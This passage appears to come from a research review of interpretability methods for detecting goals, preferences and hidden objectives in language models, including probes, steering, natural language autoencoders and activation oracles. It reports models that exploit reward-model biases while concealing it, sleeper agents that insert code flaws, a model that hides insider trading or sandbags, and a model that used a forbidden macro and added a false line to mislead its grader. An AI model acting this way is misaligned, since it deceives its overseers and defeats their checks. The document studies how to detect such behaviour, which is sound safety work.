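To find out what the agent represents, Arghal and colleagues used a probe that takes an activation and the coordinates of one cell. It classifies the cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor, with a fifth class for positions outside the smaller grids. Running the probe on every cell produces a map. Most of the results use activations from layer 15, at the last tokens before the model starts its written reasoning.

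The two-layer probe's 75.7% accuracy on 11-by-11 grids was far above the linear probe's 39.1%, though the linear probe's set-up put it at a disadvantage. (The conference poster by Arghal and colleagues seems to assign the 39.1% to 15-by-15 grids and to put the linear probe at 31.6% on 11-by-11 ones.)

Overall accuracy barely reflects how well the probe finds the goal, which occupies only one cell. Recall is the share of true goal cells that the probe labels "goal", and precision is the share of its "goal" labels that are right. On 11-by-11 grids, recall was 83% and precision only 15%. Each grid has one goal, so the probe labelled about 0.83 / 0.15 ≈ 5.5 cells per grid as the goal. These cells cluster around the true goal, so Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model has a coarse map.

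The way the probe was trained probably explains some of the blur. Arghal and colleagues duplicated examples of rare classes until all classes were equally common, so the training data had as many goal cells as open-floor cells, although a real grid of this size has one goal among 121 cells. A probe trained this way labels cells "goal" too often. But some blur remains when the researchers pick only the most goal-like cell in each grid. That cell was the goal in about 80% of the smallest grids and at most 40% of the largest, although on average it was less than two steps from the goal.

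After the model had written its reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. Recall for the goal fell from 83% to 56% and precision from 15% to 4%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the layout towards the choice of the next move. Attention can still reach the grid in the prompt, so the drop shows only that the last tokens carry less information about it. Those tokens still carry some information about the goal. A two-layer probe for the number of steps to the goal was off by 3.2 steps on average before reasoning and 2.7 after, although another measure of its fit got slightly worse.

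### Judging moves against the decoded map

An agent that misjudges the position of the goal may make a move that is wrong in the real grid but sensible on its own map. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues took the most probable agent and goal cells from the decoded map, used A* to find the optimal moves between them, and compared these with the agent's move. The recovery rate, which is the share of real mistakes that would have been optimal on the decoded map, averaged 57.9% across grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial part of the agent's failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

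That inference requires an estimate of how often a mistake would look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, and Arghal and colleagues do not give one. In a nearly open room, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being optimal on a slightly different map. The recovery rate was 88.4% in the most open grids where the agent made mistakes and 37.4% in full mazes, where only one direction is ever right.

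The reverse comparison is less favourable to the decoded map. On 15-by-15 grids, out of 1,000 moves, about 213 were mistakes in the real grid, and 128 of those were optimal on the decoded map. About 215 were mistakes on the decoded map, and 131 of those were optimal in the real grid. Each map therefore explains about the same number of moves that the other does not. If the agent acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does, but across all grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% in the real grid.

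Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing a single cell each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they considered the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions instead, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But with more candidate positions, more moves count as optimal for at least one of them, so the score would tend to rise even if the candidates were drawn at random from the cells around the true position. A fair test would compare the decoded candidates with random ones. The mistaken-belief explanation is plausible, but the recovery rate alone does not establish it.

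### Decoding ten moves at once

Arghal and colleagues trained their plan decoder on the moves from 3,000 episodes and tested it on 300 others. The decoder outputs ten moves at once, so no prediction can build on an earlier one.

The best decoder had two layers. It predicted the next move correctly in 66.5% of cases from activations taken after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% from those taken before. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning worked better, and the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Arghal and colleagues compare these figures with the accuracy of guessing each move separately.

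This baseline is very easy to beat, because agents in a grid often keep going in the same direction. Suppose each move repeats the previous one with probability 0.8. Guessing the same direction for five moves then gets all five right with probability 0.25 × 0.8⁴, or about 10%.

| Moves | Decoder, before reasoning | Guessing each move separately | Guessing once and repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% | 25% |
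| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% | 8.2% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% | 6.6% |

The repeat rate of 0.8 is an assumption, because Arghal and colleagues do not report how often moves repeat. The rate must be lower in winding mazes than in open rooms. The repeated guess matches the decoder's 7.3% if moves repeat about 74% of the time. If the decoder could read only the next move, with its actual accuracy of 41.5%, and then repeated that move, it would reach 7.3% at a repeat rate of only about 65%.

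Predicting all the moves together does not rule this out. All ten outputs are computed from the same three activations, so each can independently repeat the next move decoded from them. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a repeated-move baseline, or a baseline that uses only the prompt or the coordinates of the agent and the goal.

Besides the one-shot design, the paper uses decoder size as a control. It argues that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, larger decoders should consistently do better, and the four-layer version did not. This is some evidence against a decoder that navigates, although a large one may also have overfitted the 3,000 episodes. It does not rule out repetition, which requires hardly any capacity. The average plan was also only 4.93 steps long, so there was little long-range planning to detect.

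The result for a single move is firmer, since 41.5% is well above 25%. But a decoder that could read the positions of A and G might work out a likely direction from them. The 66.5% after reasoning is less impressive than it looks. Arghal and colleagues note that by then the model has usually settled on an action in its written reasoning and gives it a probability close to 1. The decoder still missed about a third of the moves.

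### Patching the maze

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the agent's move by patching. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of either the agent or the goal, kept the pairs that called for different moves, and copied activations from one run into the other. They patched layer 7, 15 or 23 at one of four places: all the grid tokens, only the changed cells, the last tokens before the reasoning, or the last tokens before the action. None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the move.

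Patching every layer at once did change it. According to the main text, this worked only at the grid tokens or at the last token before the action, but the appendix describes patching across all layers as always effective. Success at those two places was almost guaranteed. Patching the grid tokens at every layer gives the rest of the network nearly the same information as a prompt with the other grid, and patching the last token at every layer includes the final layer, from which the model computes its next word.

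The experiment therefore does not locate a goal or plan that the agent uses. The failures at single layers don't show that the agent lacks one, because the original grid and written reasoning remain available elsewhere in the network.

### A goal or the letter G

Even a perfect map would not show that the probe had found a goal. The prompt labels one cell as the goal, so a probe could find that cell even in a network that only tracked each letter's position. In Chalmers's terms, the probe recovers a content (where G is) without showing the agent's attitude towards it.

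Further experiments by Arghal and colleagues show that the agent can be drawn to something other than the goal marked in the prompt. When they placed a locked door across the route and a key elsewhere in the grid, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The 75% figure is less striking than it sounds, because about half of all moves on open floor bring the agent closer to any given cell.

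In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of episodes. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of episodes, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data that collecting keys leads to progress in games. The prompt could also be the cause, because even when the grid has no door, it describes how keys work and emphasizes that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. In either case, the agent sometimes moves towards something that is neither the stated goal nor a means to it.

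These tests measured only behaviour, but they suggest a better test for probes. A researcher could mark two cells X and Y, name either one as the destination in the instructions, and check whether the decoded goal follows the instructions or the letter. That would still not separate an instruction from a goal the agent has adopted, but the episodes where the agent detours to the useless key would help. In those episodes, a readout of what the agent is pursuing should switch to the key before the detour begins, while a readout of the instruction should stay on G.

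### Which tasks a model prefers

In the maze, the prompt assigns the goal. Models also favour some outcomes when nobody assigns a goal, for example when they can choose between two tasks. Brown and Young derived scores for such preferences from maze agents' choices but did not look for the preferences in the activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the activations of two language models, Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

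They collected 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, stories, ordinary requests and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time and let it carry out one of them. From these choices they computed a score μ for each task, called its utility. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

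where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have the same utility, the model chooses each half the time. If A's utility is one point higher, the model chooses A about 84% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues gave the model a different prompt containing only one task, recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from it. The model is not comparing tasks at that point, so the probe cannot simply read the outcome of a comparison. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen (1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers left a whole topic, such as maths, out of the training data, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

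Much of this can be predicted from the task alone, since the model prefers maths and avoids harmful requests. In the earlier report, a probe on Gemma reached 0.82 on topics left out of the probe's training. A probe on the same model before assistant training reached 0.63, and a baseline using a small text-embedding model reached 0.35. A reader objected that this embedding model was too small for a fair baseline, and a larger one came close to 0.63. Gilg and colleagues adopted the larger embedding model as their baseline, and their probes still beat it.

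A more demanding test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. When the prompt included a sentence such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The researchers also wrote ten-sentence biographies for Gemma and changed only one sentence, from loving something to disliking it. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe's score changed more for the matching task than for any of the other 49. But someone who read both the biography and the task could also predict these changes, so they don't prove that the model holds a separate evaluation.

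The evil persona provides a stronger control. Gilg and colleagues told the model to be a character who enjoys cruelty, and inserted prewritten replies that fulfilled either a harmful request or a harmless version of it. Gemma's probe scored the harmful version 4.52 points lower than the harmless one without the persona, but 1.15 points higher with it. A probe on the text embedding of the same conversations still scored the harmful version lower with the persona, though the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

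The reversal was clear only in Gemma at the end of the inserted reply. At the end of the user's request, and in Qwen, the gap only shrank. The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, which suggests that it may detect something like general approval, not just task preferences.

### Preferences under other personas

Gilg and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on the assistant persona predicts only the assistant's preferences, whichever persona is active. They compared how well the probe predicted another persona's utilities with how closely those utilities matched the assistant's. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with them. The probe must therefore detect something beyond the assistant's preferences, although the relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts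 for only about 6% of the variation.

The result also seems to depend on details of the method. In the earlier report, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.74 for two ordinary characters, 0.38 for a villain, and −0.16 for a sadist with the same name as the evil persona in the later one. The two studies used different tasks and read the activation at different tokens.

Across seven personas, every probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' utilities would suggest. But the predictions were still strongly biased towards the persona the probe was trained on. Among pairs that excluded the assistant, they had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and 0.43 with those of the active persona. If a model changed persona, the probe's predictions would therefore still mostly reflect the old preferences.

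Transfer failed almost entirely in one case where the persona came from training rather than a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to behave like a sadist. The predictions of the probe for the ordinary assistant then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and those of a probe for the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. On their own personas, the two probes reached 0.94 and 0.71. In a smaller Llama model, a probe did transfer to fine-tuned characters, including one trained to hide malice behind helpful advice, although the correlation for that character was only 0.25. The evidence is too limited to show when training preserves the direction that a probe reads.

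### Steering the choice between tasks

In the earlier report, adding the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at those of the other shifted the model's choice by about 17 percentage points, and only for pairs where the choice was already uncertain. Gilg and colleagues obtained a far larger effect in Gemma by steering at layer 23. Over 150 pairs, the probability that the model chose a given task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99 as the steering strength went from −6% to +6% of the usual size of an activation. Random directions had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing some of the results, but the effect is too large for that choice to explain it.

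The probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, whereas steering worked best at layer 23 and hardly at all above layer 35. In Kobayashi and colleagues' study of subgoals, the best place to read them also differed from the best place to change them.

High probe accuracy did not guarantee effective steering either. In a pilot with ten pairs, Gilg and colleagues steered Qwen at the layer where the probe was most accurate, with a correlation of 0.946. This changed the probability of choosing a task by 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering did not help. Gilg and colleagues suggest the cause may be Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.

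When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from every token, 98–99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more choices, which is hard to explain if the probe's direction carries the main signal. The researchers think the choice depends on many directions, so removing any single one has little effect. The steering result therefore shows that this direction can control the choice, but not that the model normally relies on it.

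The vector might also make a task more prominent without making the model value it more. Gilg and colleagues can rule out one simpler alternative, that the vector only strengthens obedience to the persona, because steering harmless tasks upwards made the evil persona choose them. They acknowledge that this does not exclude every explanation based on prominence.

The researchers used patching to trace the choice to a later stage. They showed Gemma two tasks in one order and inserted the activation from the end of a prompt with the reverse order. Patching a single layer from 28 to 34 changed the chosen task in more than half of the cases, while patching a layer up to 24 or from 35 onwards had almost no effect. Arghal and colleagues tested only three layers, so they could have missed an effect limited to a range like this. The patch still changed about 31% of choices when the two prompts contained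 unrelated tasks, compared with about 84% when the tasks were the same. With unrelated tasks, it can only have carried a position, something like "choose the second task".

These preferences resemble goals in that they help predict what the model will choose in new situations. But each choice was a single decision about which request to fulfil. Gilg and colleagues did not test whether the same direction guides an agent through a task with many steps.

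### Memory needs during longer tasks

Agents on long tasks accumulate more text than they can easily process, so they may need to summarise old material or retrieve something they removed earlier. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations reveal these needs just before the agent acts.

The researchers gathered 72,912 decision points from 2,521 long agent runs on 600 questions. A language model labelled the points at which the agent needed to compress its history or retrieve earlier evidence. The researchers then trained linear probes on Qwen3.5-9B's activation at the last token before the next action. When they divided the data, they kept all points from the same question together.

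| Input to the readout | Compression (AUROC) | Retrieval (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the context and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Metadata | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Activation, linear probe | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Activation, two-layer probe | 0.827 | 0.763 |

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Compared with that baseline, the length of the history already predicts much of the need for compression but very little of the need for retrieval. Adding the activations improves both predictions, and a two-layer probe does no better than a linear one. The metadata contain nothing about the subject of the task, so this comparison cannot show whether the words alone would be enough to make these predictions. Wang and colleagues also ran controls based on the surface text, which address this question more directly. They describe their results as predictive, not causal.

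They next cut the input to the instructions and the two most recent exchanges, about 26% of the original length. The AUROC fell from 0.829 to 0.776 for compression, but only from 0.780 to 0.761 for retrieval. The recent text therefore contains most of the evidence that the agent needs something from earlier, perhaps because the agent refers to a result it can no longer see.

These signals are not strictly intentions, because the labels record another model's judgement of what the agent needed. An agent may need to retrieve a document without being about to do so. In the practical system built on the probes, the same frozen Qwen3.5-9B reads the history while other models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choose the actions. The activations therefore come from a model observing the agent and cannot contain the agent's own plan.

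They can still be useful. The system compresses older history when at least three of five probes agree. On 260 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced the average number of tokens per task from 2.69 million to 0.72 million, while the average score hardly changed (69.9 before, 69.4 after). Wang and colleagues' main component test switched compression off and did not replace the probes with a simple length limit. It is therefore uncertain how much of the saving comes from reading the activations rather than from compression itself.

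## Finding objectives that a model does not state

In the maze and task-choice experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for and could label the activations accordingly. An auditor who suspects that a model has acquired some unintended objective can't do this, because they don't know what the objective is. A probe for "this model is promoting a particular brand" needs examples with and without that objective, so the auditor could train one only after identifying the objective some other way.

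An auditor who doesn't know a model's objective can train a probe on something related, such as ordinary lies, and hope that it also responds to the objective. The auditor can also use a decoder that describes activations in words. Either method could fail without anyone noticing, so researchers first test them on models in which they have planted an objective.

### A model trained to exploit its graders

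Researchers call such test models "model organisms", a term from biology. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used one. That model's objective concerns reward models, networks that predict how people would rate a reply. Developers use these predictions as rewards when training a language model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained. In the first stage, the model learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Marks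 and colleagues found that their model also showed biases that the second stage had not rewarded. This suggests that it had learned to do whatever reward models supposedly like, and not just a list of separate habits.

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about its objective or training. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. The comparison doesn't show whether access to the parameters or to the data explains the different results, because the successful teams had both.

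In later work, Lindsey and colleagues found features for reward-model bias in the organism. These features were often active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, automated auditors succeeded when the sparse autoencoder's training text included the invented documents and failed when it did not. The autoencoder may therefore have mainly helped the auditors search for incriminating documents, which might not exist for an objective that arose by accident.

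An objective is easier to find when the model does not hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on five models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that openly sabotaged Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The result is little evidence that the same methods would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

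### A probe built from two sentences

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, April 2024) was an early attempt to detect a hidden objective with a probe trained on something else. It used models from Anthropic's earlier research that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. The aim was to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would insert a flaw.

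The training data consisted of two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between the activations h at the last token, taken from a middle layer:

w = h("no") − h("yes").

The researchers then computed w·h at the end of each test prompt, before the model wrote any code. The AUROC was 99.3%, although neither training text mentions a year or contains code.

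Two checks support the result. Changing the year hardly affected the probe's score on questions unrelated to coding, which these models answer normally in either year, so the probe was not merely detecting the date. The same method found no separation in a similar model without the sleeper-agent training.

A third check showed that the method worked so well because the two kinds of prompt produce very different activations, which makes its success less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. Picking that direction required knowing the answers, but no random direction could score that high if the activations were similar. In some layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among the coding prompts. Probes built from questions with one obviously false answer also did well, scoring up to 98.7%, so the method's direction might represent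 something as broad as "this is wrong".

Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how the training inserted the trigger, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show the same signal. Smith and colleagues also question whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or only executes a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, the experiment shows that a probe can detect a trigger, which is simpler than detecting an objective.

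### Deception probes and false alarms

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried a harder kind of transfer. They trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest text, using Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then tested whether the probes could detect the model hiding insider trading from its manager or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of the probe types they compared, logistic regression was best at telling deceptive replies from unrelated text.

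The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies in the tests. The objections about role-play could apply to the labels, since the insider-trading test casts the model as a trading bot.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a problem when deception is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 replies are deceptive. A probe that detects 95% of them raises 95 correct alarms, along with 999 false ones from the 99,900 honest replies. Fewer than one in ten of its alarms are correct. People could still use the probe to select replies for a closer look, but they could not act on its alarms alone.

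*AgentDecept* (2026) reports much weaker detection at low false-alarm rates. It tests tool-using agents under pressure for signs of behaviour such as falsifying results. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Google's Gemini, within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found. But the probe caught only 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. Because the AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, it can be high even when a probe performs poorly at the few thresholds that rarely raise false alarms, which are the ones a monitor has to use.

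*AgentDecept* reports false-alarm rates per turn but detection rates per transcript. If each turn in a harmless 20-turn transcript had an independent 2% chance of setting off the probe, about a third of such transcripts would contain at least one false alarm.

In this test, the researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an openly available model, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe therefore detects what a second model represents about a transcript it is reading. It may be a useful monitor, but it can't detect an intention that leaves no trace in the transcript.

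### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, returns a few short paragraphs about an activation without being asked about anything in particular. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description z.
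2. The activation reconstructor receives only the description. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map, and outputs an estimate of h.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction, ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖². The researchers don't need to know what any activation means, because the activation itself is the target for the reconstruction.

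The reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions by ordinary regression. The verbalizer has no correct description to copy, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of one activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. If one description gives a squared error of 0.2 and another gives 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

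The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Both models therefore started with readable descriptions and a score of 0.3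 to 0.4. This training also introduced Opus's assumptions about how language models think, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not studied the resulting biases carefully.

Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Most of the information must therefore be in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code.

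### Editing a description to change behaviour

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to steer a model by editing the descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in these descriptions, passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the activation at one token of the prompt.

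Opus then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. The edit added no new information about odd numbers, so it seems to have changed what the model represented about the reward rather than simply promoting a particular answer. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

They also revisited the couplet about the carrot. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house" in the description at the line break changed the rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts. Some of the other attempts produced nonsense.

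### Invented detail

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check such statements against the text and found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

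Better reconstruction made the descriptions more informative on other tests but not more truthful, since the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

These patterns come from statements about the input, which anyone can check, and may not hold for statements about the model's beliefs or aims. A description such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader" could be false even if it recurs at ten tokens, because the verbalizer may have learned that such a claim is plausible for that kind of text.

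### What the descriptions added to audits of Claude models

Anthropic used the method in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one example, which also appears in the Mythos system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's testing), a training task prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The model gave no reason in its written output, but the descriptions referred to a grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead it.

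In an example from the Opus audit, a similar description would have wrongly suggested that the model planned to deceive the user. A tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. If Opus had planned to deceive the user, such references would probably have appeared earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had already worked out the sum and used its own answer. Tracing the influence of sparse-autoencoder features supported this, since features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem.

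They also measured how often Opus represented that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the reply as aware if the description of any one of them mentioned a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of replies in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, Opus never said that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, as it should if the descriptions reflect the model's suspicions. A belief that a test is under way isn't an objective, but it matters to an auditor because a model might behave differently when it suspects one.

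### Finding the planted objective without the training data

The model organism trained to please reward models allows a more direct test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate it with different combinations of tools. They counted an investigation as successful only if its report established that the organism knew its quirks exploit reward-model biases. Identifying a quirk, such as adding chocolate to recipes, did not count as success by itself.

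Auditors with the autoencoder's descriptions succeeded in some runs even when they could not search the training data. Typically, an auditor prompted the model until it showed a quirk, then read descriptions that labelled the quirk as a known reward-model bias. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. They included one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the quirks.

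The descriptions did not always help. Auditors who could search only the text from the first training stage soon found the invented Oxford documents, and the descriptions did not improve their success rate. When auditors could also search data from the second stage, they concentrated on it and did worse, and in that case the descriptions helped. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that auditors found.

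The objective was easier to find than it would be in an unfamiliar model because the researchers already knew which layer to examine. They took activations from just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had located a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network produced descriptions of particular quirks but none of reward models. An auditor who didn't know which layer to use would have to train autoencoders at several, which takes a lot of computation. Training a single autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller model than the largest Claude models, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

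The verbalizer also began as a copy of the organism, so its parameters already contained what the organism had learned about the Oxford study. If an activation represented only "chocolate in an omelette recipe", the verbalizer might still associate this with the study and mention reward models. The mention would tell the auditor something true about the model, because the association comes from the model's own training, but it would not show that the objective was active when the model wrote the recipe. A verbalizer made from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was never trained on the invented documents, could help to show whether the information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's parameters.

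### Decoders that answer questions

Like LatentQA, an activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it whether that model is withholding something. Training the oracle requires questions with known answers, so its accuracy on hidden objectives, like that of the deception probes, depends on how well the training transfers to them.

In *Meta-Models*, an early version of the idea, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of transfer. They trained a small model to answer yes-or-no questions from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then asked it whether Llama was lying. It was right about 75% of the time after training on sentiment questions alone. When they added questions about emotion and language to the training, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the results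 suggest that more training topics do not guarantee better transfer.

The wording of the question matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simply rewording the questions shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A question contains hints about what a plausible answer would be, which are absent when a verbalizer produces an undirected description.

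### A word the oracle fails to report

An oracle can also fail to report information that is present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play a guessing game in which each copy gave clues to its one secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of different copies and tested whether each oracle could name the secret word.

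It would be natural to expect the best results from an oracle trained on a copy with the same secret word, since it has had the most practice with such activations. The opposite happened:

| Activations used to train the oracle | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no secret word | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
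| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

These figures come from copies trained only on the game. For copies that learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and differed less from one another. The loss was specific to the word an oracle was trained on. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

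The oracle trained on the original model could still name the word, so the activations still contained it. The word also seems to have reached the failing oracle's own activations, since linear probes on them at layer 33 identified it far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the failing oracle's training in a few layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the probability of the right word, so the training must have changed how those layers pass the information on to the answer.

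They are more cautious about the almost perfect results from probes trained directly on the copies. The training and test data included activations from the same copies, so a probe may have learned to match a particular copy to its word using some other trace of that copy's training. The 94% is stronger evidence because that oracle's training included none of the copies.

A plausible reason for the blind spot is that the secret word left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was almost never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiment doesn't establish this, and it covers only one model and five secret words, which are much simpler than objectives. The blind spot could still matter in practice, because an auditor might well train an oracle on the suspect model, which seems the obvious way to improve the oracle.

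Natural language autoencoders could have a related weakness. Their training rewards descriptions for explaining how an activation differs from others. The reconstructor can learn to add whatever all activations have in common, so descriptions don't have to mention it. The descriptions could therefore omit an objective that is equally active on every input. The organism's objective was easier to find because the descriptions mentioned reward models most often at the start of the assistant's turn.

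### When a probe and a decoder disagree

In a test model with a known objective, researchers can compare a linear probe with a decoder that answers in words. The conclusions depend on which of them succeeds:

| Probe | Decoder | Conclusion about the model | Conclusion about the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds it | reports it | The activations contain the information, if the probe passes its controls. The model may or may not use it. | It can report this objective in this model, though it may have guessed from context. |
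| finds it | doesn't report it | The activations contain the information, if the probe passes its controls. | It has a blind spot, or cannot put this information into words. |
| doesn't find it | reports it | The information may be present in a nonlinear form, or absent. | It reads a nonlinear code, draws on its own parameters, or invents the answer. |
| doesn't find it | doesn't report it | Nothing follows unless similar tests would have detected the objective. | Nothing follows without a similar objective that it can report. |

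Bersia and Gaintseva observed an oracle that failed to reveal a secret the model had. Without a probe or a second oracle, an auditor would have taken that oracle's answer as evidence that the model had no such secret.

In a real audit there is no such probe, so when a decoder reports no hidden objective, the auditor can't tell whether the decoder missed one or the model has none. As a precaution, the auditor can use several decoders with different training, and can also plant a harmless secret in a copy of the model and check whether the decoder reports it. Success would show that the decoder can report that secret, but it might still miss the real objective, which could take a different form.

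### Comparing a model with others

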